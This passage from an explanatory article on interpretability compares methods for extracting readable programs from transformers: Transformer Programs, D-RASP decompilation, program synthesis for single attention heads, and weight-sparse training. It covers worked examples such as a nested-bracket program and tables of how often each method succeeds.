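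A model can be transparent in one sense but not another. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. He warns that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A computer can run the frequency programs easily, but the programs are not simulatable because a person can't keep 96 interacting components in mind.

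Friedman and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that one can read a program for a complex task as "a collection of individually interpretable feature functions, rather than a single interpretable algorithm". They add that a reader can still trace how information moves between components, but concede that the programs can be complicated and unintuitive.

Their defence works best when the answer depends on many separate clues, as in text classification. Even there, the purpose of a rule can be unclear. In a program that classifies questions, one head uses a learned category of the current word to choose which word to read. Seven of the 16 categories send it to position 1, six to position 4, two to position 5 and one to position 2. The rule is easy to follow, but the code doesn't show why the categories are grouped this way.

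The defence is weaker for ranking because the order of the digits depends on comparing their counts. Someone could describe every counting head correctly and still not know which digit the program will put second.

Some questions can be answered without understanding the whole program. Because every head reads named variables, Friedman and colleagues could count which variables the heads read across the RASP tasks. Most categorical heads in the first layer use positions as both query and key, and copy a token. A similar count for an ordinary transformer would first require finding its variables.

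On very simple tasks, a single component can contain the whole algorithm. Sochirca and colleagues trained a one-layer program to move the first letter to the end and every other letter one place to the left. In one head, each position reads the next one, and the last position reads the first letter. Another head only distinguishes the start marker from everything else, which the task doesn't require.

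Oosterlaar and colleagues had hoped to use the code to find out whether networks learn general algorithms. They trained networks on inputs of up to 10, 20, 30 or 40 tokens and, for most tasks, tested them on inputs up to ten tokens longer. Training on a wider range of lengths generally helped, but accuracy on longer inputs stayed well below training accuracy except on the histogram task. They would have had to read a network's program to check whether it had learned the underlying algorithm, and they left that for later because the code was too hard to follow, so their evidence about what the networks learned came from test scores, as it would for an ordinary transformer.

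Researchers can check all of a program's answers without understanding how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. The simplest proof runs a network on all 16.8 million inputs and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. They used what they knew about the network's parts to reduce the computation by a factor of about four million. But this shorter proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 95.31%, and even shorter ones guaranteed about 70% or less, because the explanations they relied on didn't account for everything in the network.

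Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding. By that standard, running 335,922 histogram inputs shows very little understanding, although it proves the answers are right. A shorter proof might show that one head counts the matching digits and that the classifier always scores the label equal to that count highest. For the retrained program that adds up its counts to get 49, the proof would also have to include that sum, because the count of 7 alone favours the answer 6.

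## Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

The restrictions that make Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer readable also make them harder to train, and they can't be applied to a network that already exists. Huang and colleagues instead translate an ordinary transformer into a program after training, a process they call decompilation. They start with an exact translation, which is far too long to read, then cut and simplify it as long as the program still gives nearly the same answers as the network.

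### An exact translation

The method applies to small networks built like GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The programs are written in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP closer to real attention. In D-RASP, `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of the yes or no used in RASP, and `aggregate` turns the scores into softmax weights. A new operation, `project`, converts a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

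Every program starts with the variables `token` and `pos`, which have a 1 in the entry for the current token or position and 0 elsewhere. An ordinary residual stream mixes the two instead of giving them separate columns, but the weights show exactly how. If *E* and *P* are the matrices of token and position vectors, the stream at position *i* starts out as *Et*ᵢ + *Pp*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are the two variables. Writing *M* for the combined query and key matrices of a head in the first layer, its score for positions *i* and *j* expands into four terms:

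$$(Et_i + Pp_i)^\top M\,(Et_j + Pp_j) = t_i^\top (E^\top M E)\,t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top M P)\,p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M E)\,t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M P)\,p_j$$

The network computes only the total, but each term has its own table that a person can read. The first table, *E*ᵀ*ME*, has a row for each query token and a column for each key token. It does the same job as the predicate matrix in a Transformer Program, but its entries are real numbers instead of zeros and ones. Each term becomes one `select` line. The head then averages `token` and `pos` separately using the same weights, which creates two new variables for later layers.

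Layer normalisation complicates this expansion. Before each attention or MLP step, an ordinary transformer subtracts a row's average from each entry and divides the result by the row's standard deviation. This divisor depends on the whole row, so the expansion no longer splits into separate terms. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing the divisor with a constant won't noticeably change the network's answers. They prove that if the replacement changed nothing, the D-RASP program would compute the same function as the network. In practice, they train the constants and check whether the network still gives the same answers on at least 90% of inputs. If it doesn't, they usually stop the decompilation.

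### Cutting the program down

The exact program grows exponentially with the number of layers. Each head makes a new averaged copy of every existing variable, and Huang and colleagues also split each MLP into separate functions of single variables, which doubles the total. With four heads per layer, the number of variables therefore grows tenfold at every layer. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables:

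| Layer | Variables it can read | `select` lines | Variables afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 20,000 |

Including the other operations, the program has 56 lines for a network with one layer and 16,201,616 lines for a network with four.

Huang and colleagues prune the network without ever writing out the long version. They first prune connections between whole components, then individual paths through those components, and finally pairs of queries and keys. Every connection has a gate, and closing it replaces the information on that connection with a learned constant. The constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the current one. Training adjusts the gates and constants together, trading off how closely the output matches the original network's against how many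 gates are closed.

For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program to three lines. As Huang and colleagues explain, the first line averages the tokens evenly, which gives each letter's share of the string. The second uses these shares as the scores for the answer, so the most common letter scores highest, and the third is a softmax.

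After pruning, the method tries to replace the remaining tables and MLPs with options from a small library. The attention options include `k==q` (the key equals the query) and `k==q-1` (the previous position). The MLP options include returning the input unchanged and keeping only its largest entry. The method accepts a replacement if the program's answers stay close enough to the network's.

Only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs in the published programs are library entries. The rest fit no library entry and remain learned tables or functions, which a person has to interpret from heatmaps and sample inputs. The short line counts therefore understate how much a reader has to understand.

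### A program for nested brackets

One of the decompiled networks handles strings of opening brackets, written `a`, and closing brackets, written `b`, nested at most four deep. At each position, it lists every symbol that could come next, including an end symbol. The network has one layer with two heads, and its program is:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
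prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so it averages evenly over everything up to the current position. The result is the share of start markers, `a`s and `b`s so far. There is only one start marker, so dividing the other shares by its share turns them back into counts. The difference between the counts is the current depth:

| Input so far | Start marker | `a` | `b` | Depth | Possible next symbols |
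|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | `a`, end |
| `a` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | `a`, `b` |
| `ab` | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | `a`, end |
| `aaaa` | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4 | `b` |

The second line uses a learned MLP to turn shares into answers, so the code doesn't state the rule. Huang and colleagues worked it out by looking at the MLP's outputs for sample inputs. They found that the rule permits an `a` below depth 4, a `b` above depth 0 and the end symbol at depth 0.

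This description is slightly better than the network. An exact rule would work at any length, but the network's accuracy drops from 100% on inputs of up to 100 tokens to 98.3% on inputs of 101 to 150, possibly because the shares become hard to tell apart. After 100 brackets, a difference of one in depth changes the gap between the shares of `a` and `b` by only 1/101.

Huang and colleagues also decompiled a network that sorts lists of distinct numbers, writing one number at a time. Its attention favours the smallest number that is larger than the current one. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it writes 4 first, then 9, the next larger number. When no larger number exists, the attention spreads out, which causes the MLP to end the list. This is a real sorting algorithm, unlike the rules for particular positions and digits in Friedman and colleagues' sorting program, although the two tasks aren't identical.

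### Networks that fail on longer inputs

Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. A network generalises, by their definition, if it gets at least 90% of answers completely right on the longest third of these lengths. The tasks included copying, sorting and binary addition, as well as 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as balanced brackets). The table covers the network that generalised best on each task:

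| Tasks | Networks that generalise | Of these, decompiled | Networks that don't | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (11) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages (17) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Earlier researchers had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a task has a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues interpret their results in the same way, arguing that networks that don't generalise probably rely on tangled heuristics, so no short program exists for the method to find.

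Some of their further tests support this. When they left layer normalisation in place, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. They also tried to match six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but poor beyond it, using only the shorter inputs. For three of them, the match was still close to zero once the layer normalisation was fixed. So these networks depend on normalisation even where they work well, although a short program in a language that included normalisation might still describe them.

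The method could decompile the other three networks when it had to match them only on inputs up to length 50. Huang and colleagues point out that the resulting programs wouldn't explain why the networks fail on longer inputs. But the method's original failure to decompile these three networks doesn't show that they lacked a simple procedure for the inputs they had learned to handle.

The scoring also makes networks that fail on long inputs harder to decompile. For most tasks, about two-thirds of the test inputs are longer than 50 tokens. A program can match a network that generalises by giving correct answers, but if the network gets nearly everything wrong beyond length 50, the program has to reproduce its mistakes exactly to reach 90%. The method would therefore reject a network that followed a simple algorithm on short inputs but made irregular errors on long ones.

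The method also fails on some networks that generalise perfectly. It decompiled the bracket networks for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not the one for a depth of 3, because fixing the layer normalisation changed too many answers. The depth-3 task clearly has a short program, since it needs only a different threshold from the program above, but the network may not compute its answers that way. The failure on the language `{0,1,2}*02*` is expected in theory, because the language has no program in C-RASP, the counting-based version of RASP, even though the network handled every test string correctly.

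Different random starts weaken the link further. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with the same architecture on each of eight tasks, including these five:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying strings without repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Three interleaved majority votes | 0 | 2 | 2 |

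Three copying networks generalised but could not be decompiled, while two majority networks and at least one reversing network were decompiled but did not generalise. Decompilation is much more likely to succeed on a network that generalises, but a failure is only weak evidence that the network has no simple program.

The ten networks for the most frequent letter also bear on whether a network has a unique explanation. Pruning left the networks with seven different patterns of connections, but all ten led to the same program because the code doesn't specify which head performs the computation. Leaving out that detail removes the kind of duplicate that Méloux and colleagues counted when one algorithm appeared in several places.

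### What a 90% match allows

Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold "based on common sense". It allows a program's output to differ from its network's on one input in ten. How lenient this is depends on the task, because match accuracy counts an input only if the two outputs agree at every scored position. If an answer has 50 tokens and errors are independent, a 90% match requires agreement on about 99.8% of tokens. In the task of finding the most frequent letter, the answer is a single token, so agreement on 90% of tokens is enough.

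A program can also reach the threshold without describing the network. If a network is right on 98% of inputs, any correct program agrees with it on at least 98%, even one written by someone who never saw the network. The better evidence for a decompiled program is that it comes from the network's weights through recorded steps. But some of those steps train new constants or refit an MLP to preserve the output, so the derivation isn't exact.

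The later simplifications can lower the match below 90%. The method accepts a library table if the program keeps 95% of the match accuracy it had after pruning, so a program that starts at 90% could fall to 85.5%. When the method simplifies the remaining tables, it allows a drop to 91% of that accuracy, or about 82%. These are minimums, and the average match after the library replacements is 95%. But the accuracies that Huang and colleagues print beside each program were measured before the replacements, so they don't describe the final code.

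The programs' average accuracy on the tasks is also 95%, whereas most of the original networks score close to 100%, so at least some of the disagreements are mistakes that simplification introduced. An average can't show whether those mistakes are scattered or concentrated on one kind of input, such as long strings or ties, which would matter to anyone using the program to predict the network's output.

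### Programs for single attention heads

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried to describe only the attention heads of language models, one at a time. They used four models with 1,664 heads in total: BERT, GPT-2, and the larger TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B.

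For each head, Hayes and colleagues recorded the attention weights on simple children's stories and gave a summary of them to another language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4. That model wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a full grid of attention weights. The researchers then scored the function, showed the model the function's best and worst cases, and let it revise the code once. The whole library of functions cost about $150.

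The score is intersection over union (IoU). Writing *A* for the real weights and *Â* for the program's, it is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

Identical grids score 1. Since each row of weights adds up to 1, a score of 0.70 means the program puts about 18% of the attention in the wrong place. Hayes and colleagues searched the whole library for each head's best program. Their main text gives average scores of 0.69 for GPT-2 and 0.74 for TinyLlama, but their appendix gives 0.61 and 0.67.

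An attention head's best-scoring program was written for a different head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. This suggests that the library mostly contains general templates, such as "attend to the first token", rather than precise accounts of individual heads.

Similar attention weights also don't guarantee similar behaviour, because a head's output depends on the values it reads too. Suppose the first token has the value 0, a useful word has the value 10, and another word has the value 0:

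| | First token | Useful word | Other word | Output | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real head | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Program B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Program A scores higher but captures none of the head's contribution, which program B reproduces exactly. Many heads in language models put most of their attention weight on the first token, so it can be easy for a program to score high without capturing what a head contributes.

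Hayes and colleagues therefore also replaced the running model's attention weights with the programs' weights. They started with the best-scoring heads and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. With programs from the wrong category, it rose by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so the choice of program matters.

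Deleting the heads is a more informative comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs always did less damage than deleting them. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads they replaced contribute very little to the model.

The results on six question-answering tests are weaker. Replacing 30–40% of the heads with programs had little effect on accuracy, and Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But simply deleting heads worked about as well until half were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Each test also had only 200 questions, so chance could move a score by several points. These tests show that the models can do without many of their original attention patterns, but not that the programs explain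 those patterns.

Even a perfect program would describe only which positions a head attends to. The replacement keeps the network's learned values and MLPs, so the program does not explain the rest of the computation.

### Training with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained networks that fall between ordinary transformers and specially designed ones. They kept the usual operations of a transformer but forced most of its weights to be zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many columns.

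They trained these networks on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, networks that predicted code equally well. Removing just the circuit badly damaged performance, so the network does depend on it.

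The circuit for closing a string needs only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues' method doesn't produce a program automatically; they wrote this explanation themselves after about a day of work on the circuit. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because those circuits seemed simple.

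The circuit for closing nested lists resembles the D-RASP bracket program. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause the network to miss the nesting, and the full network did fail on long lists. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also caused it to make mistakes. These tests are stronger evidence for the explanation than a good score on familiar inputs, because the explanation correctly predicted new mistakes. Dense networks of similar ability also failed on the long lists.

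The sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense networks of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues haven't scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect sparse networks ever to match the most capable models. They also say that freezing components at their average values is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

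*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, but that this was not true of dense networks.

To learn about dense networks, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one and connected them with "bridges", which are pairs of maps at each layer that translate the dense network's activations into the sparse network's and back. Training encourages the two networks to agree even when a calculation starts in one and finishes in the other.

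Gao and colleagues then changed a readable variable in the sparse network and carried the change over to the dense one. Changing the variable for quotation mark type from double to single made the dense network much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a smaller effect. Both results suggest that the dense network represents something similar to the sparse network's variables, but they don't show that it uses the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

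### What each method guarantees and costs

| Method | What it applies to | Evidence that the description matches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Programs | Networks trained with discrete rules | Exact conversion of the hard model | Lower accuracy on larger tasks, long code |
| Discrete Transformer | Networks trained with numerical variables | Formulas fitted to sampled values | Components must suit the task |
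| D-RASP | Small ordinary transformers | Usually at least 90% matching answers | Fails on some networks, leaves learned tables |
| Program synthesis | Single heads in language models | Similar attention and replacement tests | Leaves values and MLPs unexplained |
| Weight-sparse training | New networks trained on code | Small circuits that are sufficient and necessary for a task | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power |

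A Transformer Program can lose accuracy in training, before the exact conversion to code, while D-RASP can lose it in pruning, after the exact translation. Getting code that behaves exactly like its source network therefore still requires a network built for the purpose, and anyone who wants to understand an existing network has to accept an approximation and measure where it fails.
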